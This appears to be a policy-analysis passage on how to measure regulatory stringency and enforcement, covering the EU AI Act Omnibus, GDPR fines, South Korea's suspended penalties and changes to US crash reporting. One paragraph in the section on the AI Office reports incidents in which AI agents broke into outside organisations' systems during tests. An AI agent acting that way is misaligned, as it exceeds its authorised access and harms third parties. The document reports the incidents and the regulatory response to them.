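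Differences in firms' compliance costs give a rough way to estimate the enforcement factor. Suppose the yearly cost of the duty is spread evenly across firms from zero to €60,000. Complying is then cheaper for one firm in six if the expected penalty is €10,000, and for two in three if it is €40,000, so the enforcement factor would rise from 0.17 to 0.67.

The calculation leaves out firms that would comply without inspections, and it assumes that managers know the true chance of a fine, when in practice they guess it, often from news about a competitor. Raising fines may also not make up for having fewer inspectors. An €8 million fine with a 1 in 200 chance of being imposed gives the same expected penalty as a €2 million fine with a 1 in 50 chance, but courts cut disproportionate fines, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays one.

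### Five indicators

Nobody can observe the expected penalty directly, so analysts rely on figures that authorities publish or could publish.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | Inspections per year / regulated firms | A letter and a week on site may both count as one inspection |
| Share of complaints decided | Complaints decided / complaints received | An authority can raise it by rejecting cases quickly |
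| Time to decision | Median months from complaint to decision | Cases still open are missing from the median |
| Fines imposed and collected | Number and euros, listed separately | One very large fine can dominate the total, and appeals delay payment |
| Capacity | Staff and budget / regulated firms | Posts may be vacant, or their holders may do other work |

Calculating the inspection rate and the capacity indicator requires the number of regulated firms, which is unknown for the AI Act's high-risk rules. An analyst can still compare one authority's figures over time, provided the number of firms has not changed much.

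None of the five means much for a body that cannot act on its findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost every evaluation body in its sample was set up without that power, and that only 22% of the provisions it recorded are in binding law. An institute with a hundred excellent engineers and no power to issue orders or fines may influence companies through publicity, but it does not raise the expected penalty unless another authority uses its findings.

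### Fewer fines: laxity or better compliance?

A fall in fines can mean that the authority is looking less hard for breaches or that fewer firms are breaking the rule. Suppose an authority imposes 20 fines one year and 10 the next. If the number of firms in breach fell from 2,000 to 1,000, an offender's chance of a fine stayed at 1 in 100, and enforcement was as strong as before. If the number stayed at 2,000, the chance halved to 1 in 200.

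To tell these cases apart, the authority needs to know what share of firms break the rule. It cannot learn this from ordinary inspections because inspectors go where they suspect trouble. It can instead run a random audit, in which it picks firms by lot, inspects them thoroughly and uses the share in breach as an estimate for all firms. Tax authorities have long used random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

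The sample need not be large to detect a big change. With 300 firms audited in each year, a fall in the breach rate from 20% to 10% is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 20% to 18% would be too small to distinguish from chance. The method also depends on auditors recognising breaches, which is easier when they check a fridge thermometer than when they check the training data of a recruitment tool.

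Random inspections often find no violations, which makes them a poor use of a small staff. But without some random inspections, neither the government nor its critics can tell from falling fines whether firms are complying or enforcement is being neglected.

### Separating the rules from their enforcement

Economists have tried to measure how much of firms' response to regulation comes from the rules and how much from the people who enforce them. This is difficult because the two often change together, since a government that adopts a strict new law may also hire inspectors. Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, looked for changes in each that did not depend on the individual firm.

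They first estimated the share of each firm's wages that went to regulation-related tasks, using US survey data for 2002 to 2014. For twelve federal agencies, they then tracked requirements through the regulations each agency introduced and retired, and enforcement through three-year changes in the number of agency employees in regulation-related jobs. They estimated each industry's exposure to each agency by comparing the agency's vocabulary with the tasks of the industry's workers, and found, for instance, that waste management was heavily exposed to the Environmental Protection Agency. A wave of hiring at an agency should then affect compliance spending mostly in the industries that agency oversees.

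Enforcement and requirements moved separately enough to compare. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission hired heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, while the Federal Communications Commission did not. Each series alone predicted compliance spending. A one-standard-deviation rise in enforcement went with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in the growth of firms' compliance share, and the figure for requirements was 0.26. With both in the same estimate, the figure for requirements was 0.23, while the figure for enforcement fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Enforcement mattered more in manufacturing, and for smaller businesses in retail, wholesale, utilities and finance.

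The result suggests that the wording of a law matters, because US firms seem to have responded to it even when the number of enforcers stayed the same. It does not show that enforcement hardly matters. The estimate for enforcement is too imprecise to establish that the effect is zero, and the number of employees is a loose proxy for inspections and fines. Trebbi and Zhang found much the same with a narrower list of enforcement jobs, but that list still counts people and not what they did. All twelve agencies were also operating, so the data cover moderate changes in staff and include no case like an EU country with no AI authority. The study's outcome is spending on compliance staff, which may rise without anyone becoming safer.

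### The GDPR's enforcement record

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 with almost no change to its text, so any change since then in how strict it is in practice has come mainly from enforcement and court rulings. In its second report on the regulation, published in July 2024, the European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines totalling about €4.2 billion. Data protection authorities had opened over 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and were receiving over 100,000 complaints a year.

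The average fine was about €630,000, but few fines were close to that amount. Ireland's authority imposed €2.8 billion and Luxembourg's imposed €746 million, nearly all of it in a single fine on Amazon. Together they imposed about 84% of the total, largely because many big technology companies have their European headquarters in those countries. Used as an index of stringency, the yearly total would mostly reflect when the two authorities finished their largest cases.

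For an ordinary company, the number of fines is more informative. Authorities issued fewer than one for every 80 complaints. That ratio makes enforcement look more lenient than it is, because many complaints are unfounded, authorities settled more than 20,000 of them amicably, and an order to change a practice can harm a company more than a fine. The median time to close a complaint ranged from one to twelve months across countries. Large cross-border cases take much longer, but they barely affect the median because there are thousands of routine cases.

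Nearly all the authorities gained staff between 2020 and 2024, yet most still told the Commission that they had too few. This could happen if complaints and new tasks grew faster than staff numbers. Without a series of random audits, these figures cannot show whether companies complied better in 2024 than in 2018. They do show that a uniform text does not guarantee uniform enforcement. Applying the same articles in 2022, Germany's authorities adopted 3,261 corrective measures and the Dutch authority adopted 17.

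### Who enforces the AI Act?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point and the authorities that would enforce most of the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Counting notifications by country is a crude indicator of readiness. A country may have inspectors at work but not have sent the notification, or it may have registered an email address and hired nobody. The count also gives Malta the same weight as Germany, so the share of the EU's population living under a working authority would be a better measure. But where no authority exists, the chance of a fine is zero. That already matters because the bans on certain practices have applied since February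 2025 and most of the transparency duties since August 2026, although the high-risk duties start later.

The AI Office in Brussels is further along. The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that includes people who work on research, industrial policy and international cooperation. If, hypothetically, a third of them worked on enforcement, about 40 people would cover both general-purpose models and the AI systems the Office now also supervises.

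The Omnibus added a sentence to Article 64 saying that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act. This requirement is binding, but it sets no figure and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so funding still depends on the annual budget. A better measure of capacity will be the number of enforcement posts filled in 2027 and 2028 relative to the number of providers and systems the Office supervises. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, reported that the Commission was already facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

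### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 2024 Act created these powers and set their start date, so an analyst should not attribute them to the Omnibus.

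The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies with models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful class, received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels should raise the share of breaches the Office hears about.

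Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright. The copyright requests went to firms that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A firm that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine.

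In September, responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had judged insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

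The incidents may fall outside the law. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption excludes the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Act's coverage of this conduct is zero, and more inspectors would not change that. The Commission could still ask about the same companies' released models, whose providers must assess and reduce serious risks.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. An open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further, with measures up to fines and removal from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises both). The signatories also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare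 about themselves, which weakens detection. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

The publicly reported steps up to that point were requests for information, with no fines. Because less than four months had passed, this is weak evidence of laxity. The French authority's €50 million fine on Google, the first large one under the GDPR, came about eight months after that law began to apply. A more telling comparison will be possible in 2028, based on the share of the 2026 requests that led to an evaluation, an order or a binding commitment. One reason for pessimism is the argument of Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, reported in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, that enforcement of the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile.

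### New powers over AI systems: Articles 75 to 75d

The Omnibus's largest change to enforcement concerns AI systems rather than the models they run on. The 2024 Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, but it set out no procedure for the Office to fine the operators of those systems. The new Articles 75a to 75d add one, and the Omnibus also widens the Office's remit.

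Under Article 75a, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal offices. The Office can also order a company to give access to its system and explain it, appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover the costs of pursuing a breach from the company responsible. A company may decline to answer a simple request for information, though any answer it gives must be correct, but it must answer a request made by formal decision.

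Article 75c also widens the penalties by letting the Office impose standard fines for breaches of any applicable provision. The Office can add periodic payments for as long as a company refuses an inspection, withholds information or ignores an order, up to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. If the base is average daily turnover, which is the natural reading, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe about €1.4 million for each day of refusal. A company may risk a one-off fine if delay is profitable, but daily payments make delay more expensive the longer it lasts.

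This is a tightening and has to be counted as one, but it is limited. Many of the general powers already existed, and in recital 33 the European Parliament and Council describe the new articles as specifying and constraining those powers as well as adding to them. The power to enter premises applies only in the EU, while several of the largest developers do most of their work in the United States. Before a coercive inspection, a national judge may also ask what grounds the Office has for suspecting a breach. That makes random visits difficult, since a company chosen at random is not under suspicion. Random requests for documents look easier, because the Office may use its powers on its own initiative before it opens an investigation.

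The Office is also now the only enforcer for the systems it covers. A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months but may decline if it gives reasons. A single specialised supervisor avoids 27 different interpretations and spares small countries from taking on the world's largest companies, but there is no substitute if it is overworked or under political pressure. In Bauer and Knill's typology this is an arena shift, and its effect depends on the Office's staff and budget.

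Article 75b lets a company end proceedings by offering commitments, which the Office can make binding. A count of fines would miss such a case, although the company may have changed its conduct sooner than a court battle would have forced it to. But if nobody checks compliance, commitments can become an easy way to end proceedings. The analyst should therefore list them separately and note how often the Office reopens a case because a company broke its commitments. Article 75d helps by requiring the Office to publish its decisions with the companies' names and any penalties. The Office need not publish how many complaints it received, so the share of complaints decided will remain unknown unless it chooses to disclose that number.

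For the high-risk duties, the new powers will have little to work on until those duties begin.

### Lower fine ceilings for small mid-caps

The Act limits most fines to a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the lower of the two applies. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps, the next size up, but only for fines under paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 99. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €140 million, the ceilings change as follows.

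| Infringement | Amount or share of turnover | Ceiling before | Ceiling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, Article 99(3) | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €35 million |
| Most other duties, Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €4.2 million |
| Misleading information to authorities, Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €1.4 million |

The maximum penalty falls by 72% for breaching most duties and by 81% for misleading an authority. The second cut may matter more than its size suggests, because an authority that cannot rely on the documents it receives will also miss other breaches.

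A lower ceiling reduces the expected penalty only if it reduces the fines that authorities impose. If they would have fined such a company €500,000 under either ceiling, the expected penalty stays the same. If they tend to set fines as a fraction of the maximum, it falls in proportion. Suppose an authority usually imposes a fifth of the ceiling and a company in breach has a 1 in 100 chance of a fine each year. Its expected annual penalty drops from €30,000 to €8,400, so complying with a duty that costs €20,000 no longer saves it money. No authority has fined enough companies under Article 99 to show which approach authorities will take.

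There is still a good argument for the change. Under the old rule, the company with €140 million in turnover faced a maximum fine of almost 11% of its turnover, while one with €10 billion faced 3% for the same infringement. The lower ceiling makes the maximum 3% for both. For a company that thinks in absolute sums, though, deterrence depends on how the fine compares with the cost of compliance, and a smaller company's compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to its turnover.

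The Omnibus also requires member states to consider the economic viability of small mid-caps when they impose penalties. But it extends the standard fines to two more duties. The original provider of a system must help a company that turns it into a high-risk system, and suppliers of parts and models must agree in writing what information they will give the provider of a high-risk system.

### Rights bodies and Article 77

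Equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions often learn of harm before a technical regulator does, because people complain to them. Under the 2024 text of Article 77 of the EU AI Act, these bodies could demand documentation on an Annex III high-risk system directly, and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which grants access and, where necessary, obtains the documentation from the company.

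For example, an equality body may suspect that a recruitment tool rejects older applicants. If the market surveillance authority already holds the file, one message may be enough, and the body avoids a dispute with a reluctant company. If not, the body must ask the authority, which must then ask the company, while the rejected applicant may have only a few months to bring a claim. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. In a country without a working authority, the body has no one to ask.

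The new text is wider in other respects. It covers information as well as documentation and is no longer limited to Annex III systems. It also requires a machine-readable format and obliges the two sides to help each other. The European Parliament and Council stress in recital 36 that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. Data protection authorities have strong powers of this kind under the GDPR, but some equality bodies have much weaker ones, so having to go the indirect way hinders them more.

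The change can be measured by the median time from a rights body's request to the arrival of usable documents. The bodies would have to start recording the request and arrival dates now, because nobody will be able to reconstruct them later. The share of requests that an authority refuses should be reported alongside the median.

### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which requires companies, among other things, to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026. But the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year and would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations.

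In the formula, South Korea's duties get full value for time in force from January 2026, but their enforcement factor is close to zero. An analyst comparing statutes would conclude that South Korea moved faster than the EU, because its duties began while the EU's high-risk duties were about to be postponed. Likewise, the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

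Suspending fines rather than postponing a duty gives companies that mean to comply a reason to start, lets customers point to a legal obligation, and allows the ministry to learn from early mistakes without punishing them. It also causes less permanent loss, because no cut-off date moves and no product gains an exemption by launching early. However, a company that prefers to wait can openly break the law without being fined.

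South Korea's suspension of fines probably changes incentives less than it seems to, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. Even if the ministry caught and fined every offender, a company facing the hypothetical duty that costs €30,000 a year would save money by paying the fine instead of complying. Pressure on larger companies has to come from corrective orders, publicity and public contracts, so the return of fines in 2027 or later would be weak evidence that the Act had become stricter in practice.

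## Reporting and registration: when simplification removes the evidence

Authorities can only act on breaches they know about, and they learn of many from reports that firms must file. Reporting duties are also an obvious target for a simplification law, because the work they create for firms is almost entirely administrative.

Cutting a reporting requirement can make breaches harder to detect, as with the abolished fridge log, and can remove the data that would show a fall in safety. A delay or an exemption is at least visible in the legal text. After a reporting cut, accident statistics can improve simply because firms report fewer accidents.

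### A test for each cut

To judge a cut in reporting requirements, an analyst has to find out who used the reports, what they used them for, and whether another source gives the same people the same information in time to act on it. The cut is a simplification if nobody used the reports or another source fully replaces them. If people used them and nothing replaces them, the enforcement factor in the bookkeeping formula falls.

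The size of the fall depends on the other sources. If reports reveal a share *r* of all breaches, and complaints and inspections independently reveal a share *s*, the authority learns of

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)

of them. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.2, that is 44%. Abolishing the reports leaves 20%, a loss of more than half. With s = 0.8, the share only drops from 86% to 80%. The sources may also overlap, and if complaints already reveal every breach that the reports do, the authority loses nothing.

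A report with no recorded users may still matter for safety. A maintenance log may go unread for ten years, until an accident makes it the only record of what went wrong. Some reports also have an effect before anyone reads them, because a manager who has to write down a reason may notice that it is a bad one.

### Systems that providers exempt themselves

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat an AI system with an Annex III use as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. No outside body has to approve this conclusion, but the 2024 Act required the provider to document its assessment and register the system in the EU database.

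The Commission proposed to end registration and keep the documentation. The legislators kept both but shortened the registration entry. In recital 22, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and promise that a simpler entry will not undermine protection. The Omnibus deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists the information these providers must enter.

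The old wording is still in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*. Point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market. Point 6, which is still in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, requires the provider to state only which condition in Article 6(3) it relies on.

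| Information | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, name and purpose of the system | In the database | No entry | In the database |
| Condition relied on | In the database | No entry | In the database |
| Grounds for relying on it | Summary in the database, full assessment for authorities on request | Full assessment for authorities on request | Full assessment for authorities on request |
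| Member states concerned | In the database | No entry | No entry |

The public can still see which exemption a provider claims, but no longer the provider's reasons for claiming it. Suppose two companies sell recruitment software and both claim the "narrow procedural task" condition. One tool converts CVs into a uniform layout. The other scores applicants, and its provider believes this is harmless because a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the old rules, readers of the second company's summary would have seen that its reason was weak, since a score can sway the recruiter. Now the two entries may differ only in how they describe the system's purpose, and a description such as "helps recruiters process applications" would fit both.

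The register has no record of use yet, because the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027 and providers probably have nothing to enter before then. The 2024 lawmakers wanted the public to be able to search the database by keyword, free of charge, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Other likely users include journalists, rejected applicants and civil-liberties groups such as Statewatch, which reproduced the original list of entries in its *Annex II*.

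Authorities can request the full assessment, which is more detailed than the summary, but they have to know which assessments to request. Suppose 500 entries claim the same condition, 50 of them wrongly, and an authority has time to examine 25 files. If it picks at random, it can expect to find two or three wrong claims. If short summaries let it pick files of which half are wrong, it can expect to find about twelve. The authority could instead request all 500 assessments and skim them, but that would move the work from the providers to its own staff. Members of the public have no right to request an assessment, so they have no substitute for the summary.

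Deleting point 7 also saves providers very little time, because they still have to write the full assessment and only avoid condensing it into a few sentences. A better argument for the deletion is that providers might have published uninformative stock phrases or worried about revealing how their products work. Nobody can now check whether the summaries would have been useful.

Removing point 9 is harder to defend. Providers of high-risk systems must still list the member states concerned, under point 10 of Section A. An authority in Portugal will therefore be able to look up the systems on its market whose providers accept the high-risk duties, but not those whose providers claim to be exempt. A list of countries is of little use for software that anyone can download, but for a tool sold to Portuguese banks, the authority could have used it to find the files that concern it.

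By keeping the register, the legislators did preserve a useful measurement. From December 2027 the database should allow a rough count of

exempt share = exempt entries / (exempt entries + high-risk entries)

for Annex III. If the share rises from a fifth to a half within two years, either the market has shifted towards harmless tools or providers have learned to claim exemptions. Under the Commission's proposal, no one outside the companies could have calculated this figure. Without point 9, analysts can calculate it only for the EU as a whole, so they cannot see whether exemptions cluster in countries with weak authorities.

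### US crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes in which driving automation was switched on at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver must pay full attention.

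NHTSA amended its crash reporting order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the revision keeps the safety benefits of reporting and reduces unnecessary burdens. The European Transport Safety Council's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title.

| Situation | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
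|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle needs towing, without any of the criteria in the next row | Report | No report |
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report | Report |
| Automated vehicle, tow-away | Report | Report |
| Automated vehicle, minor damage | Report for any damage | Report above $1,000, or below that if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
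| Shortest deadline | One day | Five days |
| Month without a crash | Report | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

Some of these cuts pass the test easily. If a carmaker and its software supplier both describe the same crash in the same words, NHTSA learns nothing from the second report. Abolishing the monthly "no crashes" report loses slightly more information, because a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have forgotten to report one. Companies still risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for failing to report, so the loss is probably small.

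The $1,000 threshold is also carefully drawn. It mostly removes reports of minor damage caused when another driver bumps into an automated vehicle, often a stationary one. If the automated vehicle itself hits a gate or a parked car, the company must report it however small the damage. Repeated collisions like these can reveal a software fault before it injures anyone.

Dropping Level 2 tow-aways is more doubtful, because NHTSA has used the Level 2 reports. When it asked in May 2026 for renewed approval of the order under US paperwork law, its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) credited them with informing numerous investigations. NHTSA rejected a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems altogether for that reason. It defends the narrower criteria by saying it concluded from thousands of reports that "fender bender" incidents with minor damage are less likely to give it anything to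 act on. That supports the $1,000 threshold, but a car that needs towing has usually suffered more than minor damage.

NHTSA also lists its other sources, including consumer complaints, media reports, police reports and its own follow-up questions. Manufacturers must still report safety defects, whatever the order requires. These sources only partly replace the tow-away reports. A manufacturer with good vehicle data knows whether the assistance system was still on at the moment of impact, but a driver who files a complaint may not. The tow-away reports were never a complete record, though, because manufacturers with poor vehicle data often learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

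Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, argued in 2025 that the government should strengthen the reporting programme instead of scaling it back, because the real problem was underreporting. In 2026, it called mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety mandate in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

The reporting duty also runs for only a fixed term, three years from April 2025, though NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. If NHTSA neither finishes the regulation in time nor extends the order, the reports will stop in 2028 without anyone having decided to stop them, which would be a case of dismantling by default.

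### How the crash series misleads

NHTSA did not estimate in its 2026 notice how many crashes the new criteria removed from reporting. It expects companies to file 9,574 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319 hours. The 39% fall in hours does not show how many crashes are no longer reported, because it also reflects the end of empty and duplicate reports and companies' growing experience with the form.

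Comparing yearly crash totals from before and after a change in reporting criteria can mislead. Suppose companies report 1,000 Level 2 crashes in one year, including 250 reported only because a vehicle was towed and 100 in which someone went to hospital. The next year, the new criteria exclude the tow-only crashes, and people drive 20% more with Level 2 systems, which are exactly as safe per mile as before. There are now 1,200 crashes that would have been reported under the old criteria, but 300 of them are excluded, so the total falls to 900. This 10% drop could be mistaken for a fall in crashes, and the rise in the share with a hospital visit from 10% to 13% could be mistaken for crashes becoming more dangerous, although crashes rose by 20% and were no more severe than before.

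To avoid both mistakes, an analyst can apply the new criteria to the old reports. The first year then has 750 crashes and the second has 900, a rise of 20%, which matches the increase in driving. This takes a lot of work with real data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides the reports from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files. NHTSA also now sorts crashes in its charts by the system that was switched on, because companies had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving and vice versa.

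Even a consistent series of crash reports cannot give a crash rate by itself, because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it refused, explaining that the order is an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. Comparisons between companies are also distorted because a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data learns of more crashes and therefore reports more.

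Researchers use the reports despite these limits. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. The $1,000 threshold affects this kind of study because crashes in which a stationary automated vehicle is struck will make up a smaller share of later reports, which a reader could mistake for a change in how the vehicles drive.

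### Data breaches

The GDPR requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. The Commission's data omnibus would require organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours.

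Both duties would then have the same threshold, which would remove a check on organisations' own judgement. Suppose a clinic emails a list of 300 patients' appointments to the wrong address and rates the risk as real but not high. Today it must notify the authority, which may notice that the list names a psychiatric ward and order the clinic to warn the patients. Under the proposal, the clinic would not have to tell the patients or the authority. As with Article 6(3), an organisation that underestimates the risk would also keep the authority from learning of the case.

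The authority's one substitute would be the internal record of every breach, which organisations must keep and show on request. That record is enough to investigate a clinic already under suspicion, but it is much less useful for spotting a pattern, such as forty clinics that each suffer a small breach through the same booking software. None of the forty entries looks serious, and the authority has no reason to ask for them.

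The extra 24 hours are easier to accept because an organisation that has just discovered an attack often does not yet know what the attackers took, and a later report may be more accurate. Early reports are still useful, which is why NHTSA asks for crash reports while the evidence is fresh, before companies have verified them. The effect of a longer deadline is easy to measure by comparing the median time from discovery to notification before and after the change.

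The data omnibus also includes a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents, according to the Council document that describes the proposal. A bank that now reports the same attack to several authorities on separate forms could file once. If every authority still receives the information it received before, this is simplification in the strict sense.

In late 2026 none of this is law, and no obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council had gone through four compromise texts by June, according to Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026). Its October position, announced in Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches organisations must notify. Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose country chaired the talks, promised "high standards for data privacy and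 citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If the threshold rises, the yearly number of notifications will fall whether or not organisations protect data better. Authorities can prepare by marking which of today's notifications would meet the new threshold, so that they can compare figures from before and after the change.

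### Do minor reports bury serious ones?

Defenders of reporting cuts argue that an authority flooded with trivial reports overlooks the important ones. In theory, this argument holds. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 breach notifications a year, of which 200 are serious, and has the staff to examine 2,000. If it cannot tell which are serious without reading them, it finds about 40 serious cases. Suppose a higher reporting threshold then removes 7,000 notifications, including 20 serious ones that organisations had misjudged. The authority examines 2,000 of the remaining 3,000 and finds about 120 of the 180 serious cases, three times as many as before, even though 20 are no longer reported.

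The result depends entirely on the assumption that the authority cannot sort reports by seriousness. If the form asks how many people a breach affects and what kind of data it involves, a computer can rank the likely serious cases first. With perfect sorting, the authority finds all 200 serious cases before the cut and at most 180 after it. Real sorting falls between none and perfect, and a better form improves it, so standardising the form weakens the case for raising the threshold.

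There is little evidence for the reply. NHTSA's judgement about fender benders is the most direct, and it comes from people who have read thousands of reports, but the agency gave no figures to support it. Most data protection authorities reported staff shortages in 2024, which suggests that they have too much to read, but not that minor reports are worthless.

An authority could supply better evidence by calculating the share of each type of report that led it to act, such as by opening an investigation or ordering a correction. If 2,000 Level 2 tow-away reports had contributed to no investigation, NHTSA's case would be strong. The share has to include reports that mattered only in combination, because ten minor crashes with the same cause can justify a recall that one alone would not.

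A legislature can also reduce the number of reports and still have a sample of the unreported breaches checked. In the example, the authority could examine a random sample of 350 of the 7,000 minor breaches in organisations' internal records each year. If it found one serious case, the higher threshold would be leaving about 20 a year unreported, which may be acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue. If it found ten, about 200 would be going unreported.

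## Costs to firms as a measure of stringency

Governments justify reporting cuts by the hours they save firms, and total these savings for whole simplification laws. The figures can also help to measure stringency, because a strict rule usually costs firms more than a lax one. Firms spend less if a duty covers fewer of them, demands less, starts later or goes unenforced, so their spending responds to all four factors in the bookkeeping formula. Changes in spending are therefore a useful check on the formula's overall result, but they cannot show which factor changed.

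### The Standard Cost Model

Most official savings figures in the EU rest on the Standard Cost Model, which the Dutch government developed in the early 2000s and the EU later adapted. The model covers administrative costs only and multiplies four numbers:

yearly administrative cost = hourly wage × hours each time × number of firms × times a year.

Suppose 3,000 restaurants must record their fridge's temperature twice a day, and each reading takes two minutes of work by an employee paid €20 an hour. The yearly cost is 20 × 1/30 × 3,000 × 730, or €1.46 million. If 1,000 of the restaurants would keep a log anyway, perhaps because their insurer wants one, their hours count as "business as usual" in the model, and the cost of the rule is only about €970,000.

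Suppose that all 3,000 restaurants keep the log only because of the rule, and that the government is considering three ways to reduce their burden. If it accepts sensor readings, which an employee checks for three minutes a week, the restaurants save about €1.3 million, not counting the price of the sensors. If it abolishes the log, they save the full €1.46 million, so this option ranks higher in the model even though inspectors lose their evidence. If it raises the limit for meat from 5 °C to 8 °C, the model shows no saving, because it counts paperwork but not electricity.

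### Spending on compliance staff

Economists can estimate firms' compliance costs from payroll data instead of costing each form. In their study of rules and enforcement, Trebbi and Zhang measured the wages paid for regulatory tasks as a share of all wages. They identified these tasks using O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation.

A company with 500 employees and a wage bill of €25 million might have five compliance officers, each paid €70,000, who spend 80% of their time on regulation, and 20 accountants, each paid €60,000, who spend 10%. The time they spend on regulation would cost €400,000 in wages (€280,000 plus €120,000), or 1.6% of the wage bill.

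In a 2023 version of their paper, written with the legal scholar Michael Simkovic, Trebbi and Zhang estimated that the average US firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on regulatory compliance from 2002 to 2014, depending on the definition. The total came to $239 billion in 2014. NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* reports that the narrow index rose from about 1.48% to 1.58%, and the broad one, which includes corporate tax compliance, from about 3.54% to 3.84%. The broad index is more than twice the narrow one, but both rose by 7% to 8%. Such an index is therefore better for tracking change than for estimating what regulation costs.

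Counting hours gives a similar order of magnitude. Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* describes a study that estimated that US federal paperwork took 292 billion hours between 1980 and 2020, spread over 2.24 trillion forms. That is about eight minutes per form, and 3.2% of all working hours in an average year.

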